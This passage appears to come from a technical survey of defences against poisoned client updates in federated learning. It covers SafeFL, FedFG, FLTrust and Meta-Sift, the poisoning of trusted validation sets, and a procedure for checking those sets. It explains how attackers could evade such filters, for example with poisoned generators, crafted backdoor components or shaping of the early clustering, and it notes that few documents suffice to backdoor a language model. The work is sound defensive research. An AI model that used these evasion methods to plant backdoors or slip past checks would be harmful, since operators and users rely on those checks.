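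Suppose the model is a single number w, and its loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step moves w a tenth of the way towards x, so 15 steps cover 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, of the distance. The clients' data average 10, and training has moved the model from 0 to 7.94 in 15 rounds. If the server's artificial example is x = 5, training on it takes the model only to 3.97, and the squared distance from the saved model is 15.8. The gradient of that distance with respect to x is −6.3, so a step of size 0.1 raises x to 5.63 and lowers the squared distance to 12.0. After many more steps x settles at 10, so the server recovers the clients' average without seeing any client's data.

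The result is harder to interpret with images because the method adjusts labels as well as pixels. An example could end up labelled 60% cat and 40% dog, which nobody could check by looking at the picture. Dou and colleagues need only a set on which honest and malicious models behave differently, and they don't expect the examples to resemble client data. They use 100 examples even for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so only mixed labels could cover every class.

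Matching 15 rounds with 15 training steps makes sense in their set-up because each client takes a single gradient step per round. Phones usually take many steps per round, so an operator would probably have to train on the artificial examples for longer, which would add computation to each of the thousands of repetitions.

### Filtering by median loss or by cluster

Once the set is ready, the server measures each client model's loss on it every round. One version of SafeFL, SafeFL-ML, accepts clients whose loss is no higher than the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The other, SafeFL-CL, groups the losses with a clustering algorithm and accepts the clients in the largest group.

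Suppose seven clients have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 2.8 and 3.1, and the last two are malicious. The median is 0.6, so SafeFL-ML rejects both attackers and also the honest client at 0.7. SafeFL-CL would probably put the first five in one cluster and keep them all.

The published weighting formula for SafeFL-ML seems to contain a mistake. It divides each accepted client's weight by a sum over all clients, including the rejected ones. In this example, the weights would add up to 0.79. Because the server averages whole models rather than updates, every parameter would shrink by about a fifth. Dividing by the sum over accepted clients instead would correct this.

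### Detection results

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. Every client took part in every round, and the attackers were active from the start. The table gives the share of clients that each method classified correctly on CIFAR-10. The Trim attack degrades the model overall, the Scaling attack plants a backdoor with enlarged updates, and the distributed backdoor attack splits its trigger among several groups of clients. The adaptive attacker knows the defence and every client's model. FLDetector, a rival method, predicts each client's model from its past ones and flags clients whose models repeatedly differ from the predictions.

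| Attack | FLTrust | FLDetector | SafeFL-ML | SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Trim | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Scaling | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Trim and distributed backdoor | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

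Under the Scaling attack, FLTrust's final model reached 62% accuracy and gave the attacker's answer to 45% of triggered images, while SafeFL-CL's reached 79% and gave the attacker's answer to 3%. When each client held only three of the ten classes, SafeFL-CL still classified between 92% and 99% of clients correctly.

Under the combined Trim and backdoor attack, raising the number of artificial examples from 10 to 150 increased SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy from 0.72 to 0.98. Saving more models also helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 25 models.

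### Figures that don't fit the method

Dou and colleagues write that SafeFL-ML marks half of the clients as suspicious in each round. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it would flag 50, including at least 20 of the 70 honest clients (29%) even if it caught every attacker. However, they report a false positive rate of 3% for the Trim attack on CIFAR-10.

Part of the discrepancy comes from a labelling mistake. The columns for false positives (honest clients flagged) and false negatives (attackers missed) appear to be swapped. In one test on STL-10, another image dataset, FLDetector is listed as flagging every honest client and missing no attackers, yet classifying 70% of clients correctly. If it had flagged every honest client, it would have been right about at most 30%, so the figures make sense only if it flagged nobody. Swapping the columns also makes SafeFL-ML's rates under the Trim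 attack agree with its accuracy of 0.90, and its false positive rate becomes 13%.

But 13% is still less than half of the minimum. If a share m of the clients is malicious and the filter flags half of all clients, its accuracy can't exceed 0.5 + m. The paper's results for the Trim attack are above that limit at every share tested:

| Malicious share | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
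|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Clients whose losses exactly equalled the median would all pass, but exact ties should be rare. The software may have used a looser cut-off than the paper describes, though I found none in the appendix's accounts of the datasets, attacks and rival defences. The appendix's further detection results include a perfect score for SafeFL-ML with 30% malicious clients, which a median cut can't produce.

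The appendix also appears to have a copying error. A table that varies the number of clients has 45 results for each of two combined attacks, and 44 of the 45 are the same for both attacks. SafeFL-CL doesn't flag a fixed share of clients, so the limit above doesn't apply to it, and its results could be correct. But they come from the same set of tables, so an operator should reproduce them before relying on the method.

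### An honest majority in the first rounds

SafeFL can't use its artificial set to filter the rounds from which it builds that set. During those rounds, the server groups the clients' models with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and averages only the largest cluster. If attackers' models get into that cluster, they influence the artificial set that the server later uses for filtering.

In the one-number example, suppose attackers had pulled the saved model to 15.88 instead of 7.94. Distillation would then produce x = 20. If the global model were later at 15, an honest client might send 14.5 and an attacker 15.5. The honest model's loss on x = 20 would be 15.1 and the attacker's 10.1, so the filter would favour the attacker. In the published tests, the server built the set only once, so on CIFAR-10 an early mistake would affect the remaining 1,475 rounds.

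This first step strongly affects SafeFL-CL's accuracy. When Dou and colleagues replaced K-means with another clustering algorithm in the early rounds and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 0.16 to 0.28, depending on the attack.

A majority of honest clients may not be enough if their data is non-IID. If the algorithm forms four clusters, 70 honest clients might split into groups of 24, 23 and 23 according to their data, while 30 attackers who send almost identical models form the largest cluster. The attackers could also send models close enough to the honest ones to join an honest cluster, and shift the saved models a little in every round. The paper's adaptive attack follows a general method for getting harmful updates past a known defence, and the description doesn't mention trying to shape the artificial set.

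An operator could avoid much of this risk by letting only trusted clients, such as employees, take part in the first 25 rounds. Secure aggregation could protect their updates, because the server wouldn't need to inspect them. These clients also wouldn't have to return for every later round, as they would if the server used their updates as a permanent reference. The examples would still reflect the narrow range of things employees type and photograph. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

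Saving the models gives the server little that it doesn't already receive, but distillation turns their differences into examples that might resemble client data. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that clients add random noise to their models. At their highest noise level, the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers fell from 0.85 to 0.70. They don't mention limiting the length of updates, and without such a limit, adding noise gives no differential privacy guarantee.

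### Generators trained by clients

In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), each client trains a generator for the server to use. The client's model consists of an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. The client keeps the extractor and sends the server the classifier and the generator. The generator imitates the extractor's output, so the server can produce artificial features but not images.

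The generator uses flow matching, a way of turning random noise into realistic data. If a feature has a real value of 3 and a random starting value of −1, training picks a point on the line between them, such as the midpoint, 1, and adjusts the network to predict a speed of 4 there, which is the distance from start to end. After training on many such pairs, the network predicts the typical speed at each point. To generate a new feature, the server starts from noise and follows those speeds. The network also takes a label as input, so the server can request features for "cat".

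In each round, the server does the following:

1. It averages the clients' generators, using weights from the previous round.
2. It draws random labels and generates features for them with the averaged generator.
3. It runs every client's classifier on these features and measures its accuracy.
4. It measures how far each classifier's predicted probabilities are from those of the others, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and averages the distances into an outlier score.
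5. It rejects clients whose accuracy is below half the average or whose outlier score is unusually high.
6. It averages the remaining classifiers and generators, weighted by accuracy.

The limit for outlier scores adapts to how much clients normally differ. The server sets it at the median score plus about 4.4 times the median distance of all scores from that median. If seven honest clients score between 0.10 and 0.15 and three attackers score above 0.40, the limit might be about 0.22. If the honest clients vary more, the limit rises, and subtler attackers can pass.

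Wang and colleagues tested FedFG with ten clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. They compared it with several defences, including the one by Zafar and colleagues, in which the server trains a generator against the global model. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data and three malicious clients:

| Method | Reversed updates | IPM | Pull towards a bad model |
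|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Generator trained against the global model | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| FedFG | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, FedFG's accuracy stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 under all three attacks, none of which plants a backdoor. Even the best results are low for CIFAR-10, probably because the network was small.

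In most of the tests, the attackers behaved honestly for the first 20 rounds, which gave the generators a clean start that a server can't rely on in practice. When the attack began immediately, FedFG failed in one of the MNIST tests, where data was unevenly distributed and 30% of clients sent reversed updates. FedFG did better than the defence by Zafar and colleagues, which performed poorly without a clean global model to train its generator against.

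### What malicious generators could do

In each round, FedFG averages the generators before rejecting any clients, so one client could dominate the average by scaling up its own generator. The next round's first average also includes rejected clients, weighted by their accuracy.

Both of the server's checks examine classifiers but not generators, so a malicious client could upload a poisoned generator with an honest classifier that would pass. The server would then include that generator in its filtered average too.

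Suppose the poisoned average produces dog features for "cat" and cat features for "dog", and is correct for the other eight classes. A perfect honest classifier scores 80% on these features, while an attacker's classifier that swaps the same two labels scores 100%. With seven honest clients and three attackers, the attackers' share of the weight rises from 30% to 35%. The distance check might still catch them, because the honest classifiers agree with one another. But attackers who control the generator could produce features on which the honest classifiers disagree, which would raise the check's limit.

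The published tests don't include such an attack. The paper describes malicious clients that corrupt everything they send, including the generator, so their damaged classifiers help to identify them. A server could test each generator separately by checking whether the other clients' classifiers recognise its features, but this would add work and could count against an honest client with unusual data.

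The paper's convergence theorem doesn't show whether the filter would work against poisoned generators, because it assumes that the server identifies exactly the right set of honest clients in each round, except with some small probability δ. With the recommended step size, the error caused by misidentification is proportional to δ√R, where R is the number of rounds. If δ is constant, this error is ten times as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

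Wang and colleagues ran two attacks that try to reconstruct images from what a client shares, and both recovered little more than noise. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't formally guarantee privacy. Each generator imitates the features of one known client's data, so it could still reveal something about that client.

### Clients that train backdoored models on request

Clients can also generate whole models for the server to learn from. *GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems* (Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that asks some clients to plant backdoors deliberately. The server gives each of these clients a trigger with a certain size, colour, shape and position, and a label that the trigger should produce. It trains a detector on the backdoored models they return and on ordinary updates. The server then multiplies each real update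 by the detector's estimated probability that the update is harmless.

With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, 10% of them malicious, the method reduced backdoor success from 99.4% to 2.1%, compared with 39.3% under FLTrust. It also worked on triggers in sizes the detector hadn't seen, but these were all coloured patches. The detector might not recognise a backdoor triggered by a natural feature, such as the purple cars in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' example.

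The design still requires a trusted set. A malicious client could ignore the request and return an ordinary model, so the server checks that the assigned trigger works by adding it to a small set of real examples from every class. Sundar and colleagues assume that the server has these examples.

### Running these methods on phones

SafeFL puts the least load on phones, because the server does all the extra work. It also evaluates each model independently, so it works even if a phone has never taken part before, whereas FLDetector needs a history for each client. But the server must see every model separately, both to build the validation set and to use it. This rules out secure aggregation unless trusted clients supply the models for the first rounds and a trusted execution environment does the later scoring.

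Dou and colleagues tested rounds in which only some clients took part. With 20 of 100 clients per round, SafeFL-CL classified 92% of clients correctly under the Trim attack, slightly fewer than FLTrust's 93%. FLTrust was also ahead with 30 or 50 clients. Small cohorts make the early rounds riskier. If 30 of the 100 clients are malicious, a random cohort of 20 has a malicious majority about 0.8% of the time, so the chance of at least one such round in the first 25 is about 19%. Cohorts of 1,000 phones would almost never have a malicious majority if there were few attackers. The greater danger would be an attacker whose phones are always plugged in when a model for a small language launches.

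The backdoor detector requires much more work from users' phones. It needs as many clients to train backdoored models as to train ordinary ones, which roughly doubles the total work, and half of that work doesn't improve the model.

FedFG suits phones even less. Every client has to train a generator as well as a model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation and communication may be a problem with large numbers of clients. The extractor also has to stay on the device between rounds, so a phone that returns after several weeks would pair an old extractor with a new classifier. A phone that never trains wouldn't get a working model, because the server has no extractor to send it. Hospitals that take part in every round could keep their extractors up to date, and Wang and colleagues designed FedFG for that kind of system.

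## Checking whether the trusted data has been poisoned

If an attacker corrupts the trusted set, the server's filter will favour the attacker's clients, so the attacker doesn't have to evade it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say a company can make its own small set by asking employees to create and label the examples. That keeps out poisoned data from the internet, but one of those employees may be malicious.

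### What happens when the clean set isn't clean

Experiments that poison a federated server's own trusted set are rare. Xiao and colleagues replaced up to 10% of their set of 3,000 images with images corrupted by noise, and accuracy fell as the share rose. With 5% corrupted, their method did about as well as FLTrust with a clean set, but they don't report how FLTrust does with a corrupted one. The results are given only as curves, and the paper's text and caption name different image datasets. Noise is a mild test because random errors partly cancel, while an attacker would choose examples whose errors add up. No public experiment appears to have tested a deliberately crafted attack on a federated server's set.

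There is better evidence from defences outside federated learning that also rely on a small clean set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, slipped poisoned examples into the sets of five such defences:

| Defence | Poisoned examples | Measure | Clean set | Poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection of backdoored models (50 is chance) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
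| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor success after removal | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor success after removal | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy after training on wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% |

A single bad image made the first detector worse than guessing. MW-Net held up much better. It weights training examples by how much they help on the clean set, which makes it the closest of the five to update scoring. With a fifth of its clean set mislabelled, MW-Net kept more than half of its improvement over the 69.99% accuracy reached without it. However, those labels were wrong at random, and the damage evidently depends on how a defence uses its clean set, so none of these figures gives a safe limit on bad data for FLTrust.

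### How much poison reverses the server's update

A short calculation gives a rough limit. Let v be the update that the clean examples would produce. Suppose a share p of the set pulls in the opposite direction, and each of these examples pulls r times as hard as a clean one. The server's update g₀ is then proportional to

(1 − p)v − prv = (1 − p(1 + r))v

and it reverses when p > 1/(1 + r). If poisoned and clean examples pull equally hard (r = 1), the attacker needs more than 50% of the set. If r = 4, more than 20% is enough.

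Wrong labels can easily make r larger than 4. In a simple two-class model, an example's pull is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its label. If the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.9, a clean example has a pull of 0.1, and one with a flipped label has a pull of 0.9 in the opposite direction. Then r is 9 and the limit is 10%. Once the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.99, r is 99, and one flipped label cancels 99 clean examples. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the flipped example looks just like the clean ones. Real pictures differ, so their pulls only partly oppose each other. Still, the calculation suggests that a set that was safe early in training can become unsafe as the model improves.

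Poisoning lowers honest clients' scores before it reverses the server's update. In the earlier calculation for FLTrust, random noise in 100 clean examples left g₀ with a cosine of 0.71 to the noise-free update. With r = 4 and 10% poison, the clean signal halves while the noise stays the same, so the cosine falls to 0.45. At 20% poison, it is zero. Above 20%, honest clients tend to score zero, and any client that sends an update resembling the poisoned g₀ gets all the weight. If the same share of examples is poisoned, collecting more reduces only the noise, as with a mismatched set.

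### Why a backdoor needs less poison

An attacker who wants a backdoor can keep the main direction of g₀ and add a small component at right angles to it. Suppose the clean update is (1, 0), where the second parameter matters only for pictures with the attacker's trigger. If five of the server's 100 examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and each contributes (0, 4), then g₀ becomes (0.95, 0.20).

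| Client's update | Score with clean set | Score with poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Backdoor only (0, 1) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Both (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Honest clients' scores barely change, so an operator who watches only the average score would see nothing wrong. But a client that sends only the backdoor now has some weight in every round, and ordinary training may do little to remove what it adds.

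A filter based on accuracy has the same problem. If honest and backdoored models are both right on 90% of ordinary examples, then on this set of 100 the honest model scores 85.5% and the backdoored one 90.5%. A filter that accepts the higher-scoring half of the models would accept backdoored models ahead of honest ones.

The method of Xiao and colleagues might spread the backdoor without malicious clients, because it mixes the server's update, g₀, into the clients' updates. At its usual setting, it replaces 30% of an honest client's update with g₀ if the client has a cosine of 0.4, and that share includes whatever the attacker put in g₀.

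### How poison gets into each source

If 1% of users are malicious and the operator picks 100 contributors at random, the chance of at least one being malicious is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If 0.1% are malicious, it is about 10%. One bad example out of 100 would rarely reverse g₀, but a set drawn from volunteers could contain more, because volunteers aren't a random sample. Suppose 0.1% of users are malicious and all of them volunteer, while only 1% of honest users do. Attackers then make up about 9% of the volunteers, and a set of 100 would contain nine on average.

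Limiting how many examples each person can contribute helps, but small classes remain exposed. If a class has ten examples and r is 4, two poisoned ones cancel the other eight. Attackers can also skew the set by contributing genuine examples that all belong to the same class. *XFED* (2026) confirms, on a dataset of shopping records, that this kind of skew weakens FLTrust. Label checks can't catch it because every label is right, but fixed quotas for each group can prevent it.

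Employees are fewer and easier to vet, but an insider with access to the finished file can change any number of examples, no matter who supplied them.

With public data, the attacker may not need any contact with the operator. Many large image collections are lists of links, and whoever owns a linked website controls the picture. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, by buying expired domains. That is about 40,000 images, but a random draw of 100 would include one of them only about 1% of the time. The risk is much greater when the operator searches for something rare. If the collection has 200 pictures of one kind of wheelchair and the attacker controls 100 of them, half of the server's examples of that wheelchair will probably be the attacker's.

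A pretrained generator can be poisoned through its training data or by whoever last modified it. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of malicious documents can backdoor a language model, however large the rest of its training data. A backdoored generator should behave normally unless a prompt contains its trigger, so varied prompts lower the risk. But an attacker who expects operators to prompt with class names could use one of those names as the trigger. Every example of that class would then be suspect, and generating more wouldn't help.

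If validation examples are derived from the federated model, malicious clients may have shaped the model that the server uses to judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) calls its generated images a trusted reference, and also assumes that attackers know the defence and can work together. Suppose the server accepts any client whose model is right on at least 90% of the generated images, and attackers shift a decision boundary just enough to score 95%. If that shift reaches the global model, the next images will be generated as if the new boundary were correct, and the attackers can shift it again. Over three rounds, they would score 95%, 90% and 85% on a fixed outside set, so the server would reject them in the third, but they would score 95% every time on the regenerated images. Honest clients would pull the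 boundary back, so real drift would be slower.

Zeng and colleagues' experiments show the same weakness. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a backdoor called Narcissus, which alters images slightly but leaves their labels correct. They then used model inversion to reconstruct a typical image of each class, and picked the 100 real images closest to it. All 100 images picked for the attacked class were poisoned, even though about 90% of that class was clean. In 2023, Hong and colleagues found a related risk in distillation, where a poisoned model can pass its backdoor to a new model trained on examples synthesised from it. SafeFL's early clustering carries a similar risk.

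### A checking procedure

An operator can check a candidate set in this order:

1. Record the origin of every example.
2. If the examples come from a large pool, use an automatic method to choose those most likely to be clean.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the labels to label every chosen example again.
4. Remove near-duplicates and inspect any example that has an unusually large effect on g₀.
5. Lock the finished set.
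6. Build a second set from a different source, and compare the scores that clients get from each.
7. Give the best-verified examples the most influence.

For each example, the operator should record the contributor's code or the web address, the date, the people who labelled it and, if it was generated, the prompt and the exact version of the model. To detect later changes to the set, the operator can store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and have the server recompute it before each round. Two people should have to approve any change. These measures don't detect poison that was present when an example arrived, but once someone finds a bad example, the record lets the operator limit the damage by removing everything else from the same contributor, website or generator.

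### Choosing clean examples from a large pool

A trusted set needs only a small part of a large pool, so the operator can throw away anything doubtful. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for this. A model trained on clean data should predict poisoned data badly, so the method looks for the split of a dataset that makes this loss as large as possible:

1. It trains a model briefly on the whole dataset.
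2. A small second network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the model's loss on that example.
3. The method adjusts the second network so that a model trained mainly on high-weight examples does badly on low-weight ones.
4. It repeats the process from different random starts, and combines the weights that slightly altered copies of each example receive.
5. It takes the same number of top-ranked examples from each class.

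Zeng and colleagues report that Meta-Sift selected no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. They assume that most of the pool is clean, so the method could fail if attackers supplied most of the wheelchair pictures. Clean but unusual examples may also have a high loss. Meta-Sift balances classes but not dialects or kinds of camera, so the operator should check the selection against its list of client groups.

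The method is less useful for removing poison from a dataset. *SAGE* tested this on CIFAR-10 by discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked of 50,000 images, which included at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned ones, on average. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that anyone using Meta-Sift to identify poisoned examples should ideally know how many there are, and otherwise must guess a cut-off. Neither objection contradicts Zeng and colleagues' result, because the top of a ranking can be clean even if much of the poison is in the middle.

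If the operator has already confirmed a few poisoned examples, it can search for others like them. Han and colleagues give each image x a score between 0 and 1:

score(x) = Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(x, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(x, j))

The sums run over the verified images j. gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine between two images' features, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. With τ = 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to two known poisons and 0.5 to 20 clean images scores about 0.85. The method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

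With two confirmed poisons and two clean images per class, this method found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each CIFAR-10 test of attacks without triggers. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, which matters little when the pool is large. It was weaker against backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after training on the cleaned data. It also needs confirmed poison, which an operator may have only after an incident. Operators therefore have a good reason to store bad examples separately instead of deleting them.

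### What human checkers miss

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could find poisoned images. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of the images in each with a different attack, and hired 48 professional annotators, three per dataset, to inspect them.

The annotators found about 92% of the images in which only the label was wrong, and about 89% of those with both a wrong label and an altered picture. They missed more than 86% of the images that the attacker had altered but left correctly labeled, which is hardly better than guessing. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better with full-sized photographs.

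A second annotator helps mainly with wrong labels. If two people each miss 8% of the wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, both will miss less than 1%, though they will often struggle with the same images. For altered pictures, two people who each miss 86% would both miss about 74%. Annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images. If the operator discarded everything that either person flagged, it could lose about 17% of its clean examples, and perhaps more from groups that look unfamiliar to the annotators. It should ask a third person before discarding anything.

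For some tasks, the server can check the data without having a person look at it. In *CELEST* (2022), a system for detecting cyberattacks, each client keeps a small dataset of known malicious traffic. If the global model gets noticeably worse on that dataset, the client sends it to the server, which uses threat-intelligence tools to confirm that the traffic is malicious. An attacker would also have to fool those tools. However, the server can't use them to confirm an attack that nobody has reported yet, and there is no similar reference for checking private messages.

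### Outliers and influential examples

The server can first remove near-duplicates, because ten copies of one poisoned example make up nearly ten times as much of the set as a single copy. It can then recalculate g₀ with each example left out in turn, which takes 100 short calculations for 100 examples. If leaving out an example changes the direction of g₀ a lot, the server can flag that example for inspection, though it may be a correct example of something rare.

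Standard outlier tests are unreliable against careful attacks. Zeng and colleagues used several of these tests to pick 100 CIFAR-10 images per class, then measured how many of the images picked from the attacked class were clean. The Poison Frogs attack alters images but not their labels.

| Selection method | Flipped labels | Narcissus backdoor | Poison Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | 90% | 90% |
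| Closest to the class average | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Spectral test on the model's features | 82.7% | 94% | 87% |
| Loss early in training | 69.0% | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| Influence on the training loss | 72.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% |

No method beat random choice against all three attacks. The influence calculation took about seven hours on one graphics card, including training, although a set of a few hundred examples would take much less time.

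These tests can do even worse when training changes only the last part of a pretrained model, as in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch classifier. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tried six detectors in such a setting, with 20% of the target class poisoned. One detector, which clusters the model's internal features, found 72% of the poison in one attack and none in another. A second detector found about half in the first attack but also flagged 37% of the clean images. The pretrained layers never adapt to the poison, so clean and poisoned images stay mixed. The two groups separated clearly when the whole network was trained on the poisoned data. An operator could therefore train a full network on the candidate pool just for this check, if the pool is large enough.

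Given the reversal calculation, an easy precaution is for the server to cap each example's gradient at the median length before averaging. A poisoned example then can't affect the average much more than a typical clean one, and the limit returns to roughly 50%. Hard but correct examples would also lose influence, and a backdoor could still get through. Nobody appears to have tested this precaution with FLTrust.

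### Comparing two sets

Suppose an operator has 100 examples from volunteers and 100 from annotators. If each set's g₀ has a cosine of 0.71 with the noise-free update and their errors are independent, the cosine between the two updates should be about 0.50. If 10% of one set is poisoned with r = 4, the cosine falls to about 0.32. A single round is too noisy to show the drop reliably, but an average over many rounds could.

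The comparison would miss the backdoor described earlier. Even without noise, its g₀ of (0.95, 0.20) has a cosine of 0.98 with the clean (1, 0). Individual clients' scores reveal more, because the client that sent only the backdoor scores 0.21 with the poisoned set and 0 with the clean one. The server could give each client the lower of its two scores, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both sets. This would also penalize honest users. If Finnish clients score 0.4 with the volunteers' examples and 0.1 with the annotators', they would get 0.1.

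A disagreement doesn't show which set is wrong, or whether either is. Volunteers and annotators may just write differently, so someone still has to inspect the examples behind the largest gaps. Agreement can also be misleading if the sets share an origin, for example if one comes from a website and the other from a generator trained on that website.

### Giving some examples more trust

Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the set into subsets with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted ones more influence. They don't specify or test a rule for this. The simplest would be a weighted average of the updates from each subset.

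Suppose employees' examples get a weight of 0.7 and public ones 0.3, and the employees' examples produce an update v. If an attacker poisons the public subset so that its update is −v, the combined update is 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v, which still points the right way. But if the poisoned subset's update is four times as long, the combined update is 0.7v − 1.2v = −0.5v, which points the wrong way. The server should therefore scale each subset's update to the same length before combining them, as FLTrust does with clients' updates.

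*FoggyTrust* (2026) extends FLTrust with a different kind of hierarchy, dividing the clients into groups of ten and calculating trust scores within each group. This helped against crafted updates, but not when clients trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 with flipped labels. These results don't show whether grading the server's own examples works.

Grading also makes it harder to represent everyone. The examples an operator can verify best are likely to come from its employees, and some languages may appear only in public or volunteered examples. If Finnish appears only in a subset with a weight of 0.3, Finnish clients will get lower scores even when nobody has poisoned anything. An operator could set the weights separately for each language and pay to verify more Finnish examples. This would cost more than lowering their weight, but it wouldn't penalise people who write in Finnish.

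## Testing the set before it filters real updates

A trusted set can be free of poison and still make the server reject honest clients whose data it represents badly. The operator can find this out before it affects anyone by testing the set together with the scoring rule:

1. Simulate honest clients with realistic differences in their data, and run the filter without attackers.
2. Record how many updates it rejects from each group of clients.
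3. Add known attacks, and one designed to get past this particular filter.
4. Set the threshold.
5. Run the filter in production without letting it reject anything.
6. Decide in advance when to refresh the set and when to switch the filter off.

### Honest clients first

The simulated clients' data should come from a different source than the trusted set. If volunteers supplied the trusted set, the simulated clients can use annotators' examples or public data. Drawing both from one pool would repeat the main weakness of the FLTrust experiments, in which the server's examples came from the clients' data.

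The differences between clients matter just as much. Zafar and colleagues, whose server tests client models on images generated from the global model, measured how many honest updates their filters accept. As before, a lower α means that the classes are spread less evenly. At α = 100, all clients have nearly the same mix. These are the acceptance rates with no attackers:

| Filter | MNIST, α = 100 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 100 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 1 | CIFAR-10, α = 100 |
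|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 99% | 81% | 11% | 3% |
| Above the mean score | 79% | 74% | 62% | 60% |
| Better of two clusters | 85% | 78% | 65% | 68% |

The fixed threshold caught every attacker in the CIFAR-10 tests, but this shows little because it also rejects 97% of honest updates. With this threshold and no attack, the model's accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.88 for plain averaging.

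At α = 0.1, where a few clients hold most of each class, the mean filter reduced a Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy to 0.10, no better than guessing, even though every client was honest. Plain averaging reached 0.85. This contradicts the paper's statement that its filters don't reduce accuracy when there are no attackers. The same filter did about as well as plain averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so an operator who tested only those two would have missed the problem.

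An overall acceptance rate can also hide the fact that the filter rejects a whole group. If 5% of clients write in Finnish, and the filter rejects all of them and nobody else, it accepts 95% of honest updates. The operator therefore needs a separate rate for each group on its list, and enough simulated clients to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that the filter rejects at most 0.1% of a group's updates, the operator needs about 3,000 honest updates from that group with no rejections, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. These updates should come from different simulated clients, since one client's updates tend to resemble each other from round to round.

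FLTrust weights clients by score rather than accepting or rejecting them outright, so the operator can record how often honest clients score zero and how each group's share of the total weight compares with its share of clients.

### The cost of catching one attacker

Suppose 1,000 clients send updates in a round, one of them is malicious, and the filter always catches it.

| Honest updates accepted | Honest updates lost | Malicious share of all rejections |
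|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 0.25% |
| 95% | 50 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50% |

The first row uses the mean filter's acceptance rate on CIFAR-10. The server would discard about 400 honest updates to stop a single attacker who could move the average by only about 0.2% if the server limits the length of updates. Losing 400 random updates would do modest damage, since averaging 600 updates instead of 1,000 makes the result about 29% noisier. But the rejected clients are likely to be those with unusual data, and the model would learn less from them in every round.

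Shejwalkar and colleagues consider one attacker in 1,000 clients the top of the realistic range. Experiments usually include far more attackers, which makes the same filter look much better. With 300 attackers among 1,000 clients, a filter that accepts 60% of honest updates rejects 280 honest updates to catch 300 malicious ones.

In the tests by Zafar and colleagues, the mean filter also accepted more honest updates as the share of attackers grew. On CIFAR-10, it accepted 60% of them with no attackers, about 83% when 10% of clients were malicious, 92% with 20% and 96% with 30%. The rate rose because the attackers' low scores pulled down the mean, not because the filter got better at recognising honest clients. Suppose ten honest models score between 0.84 and 0.94, with a mean of 0.89. The filter rejects those below the mean. If an attacker with a score of 0.10 replaces one of them, the mean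 falls to about 0.81 and all nine remaining honest models pass.

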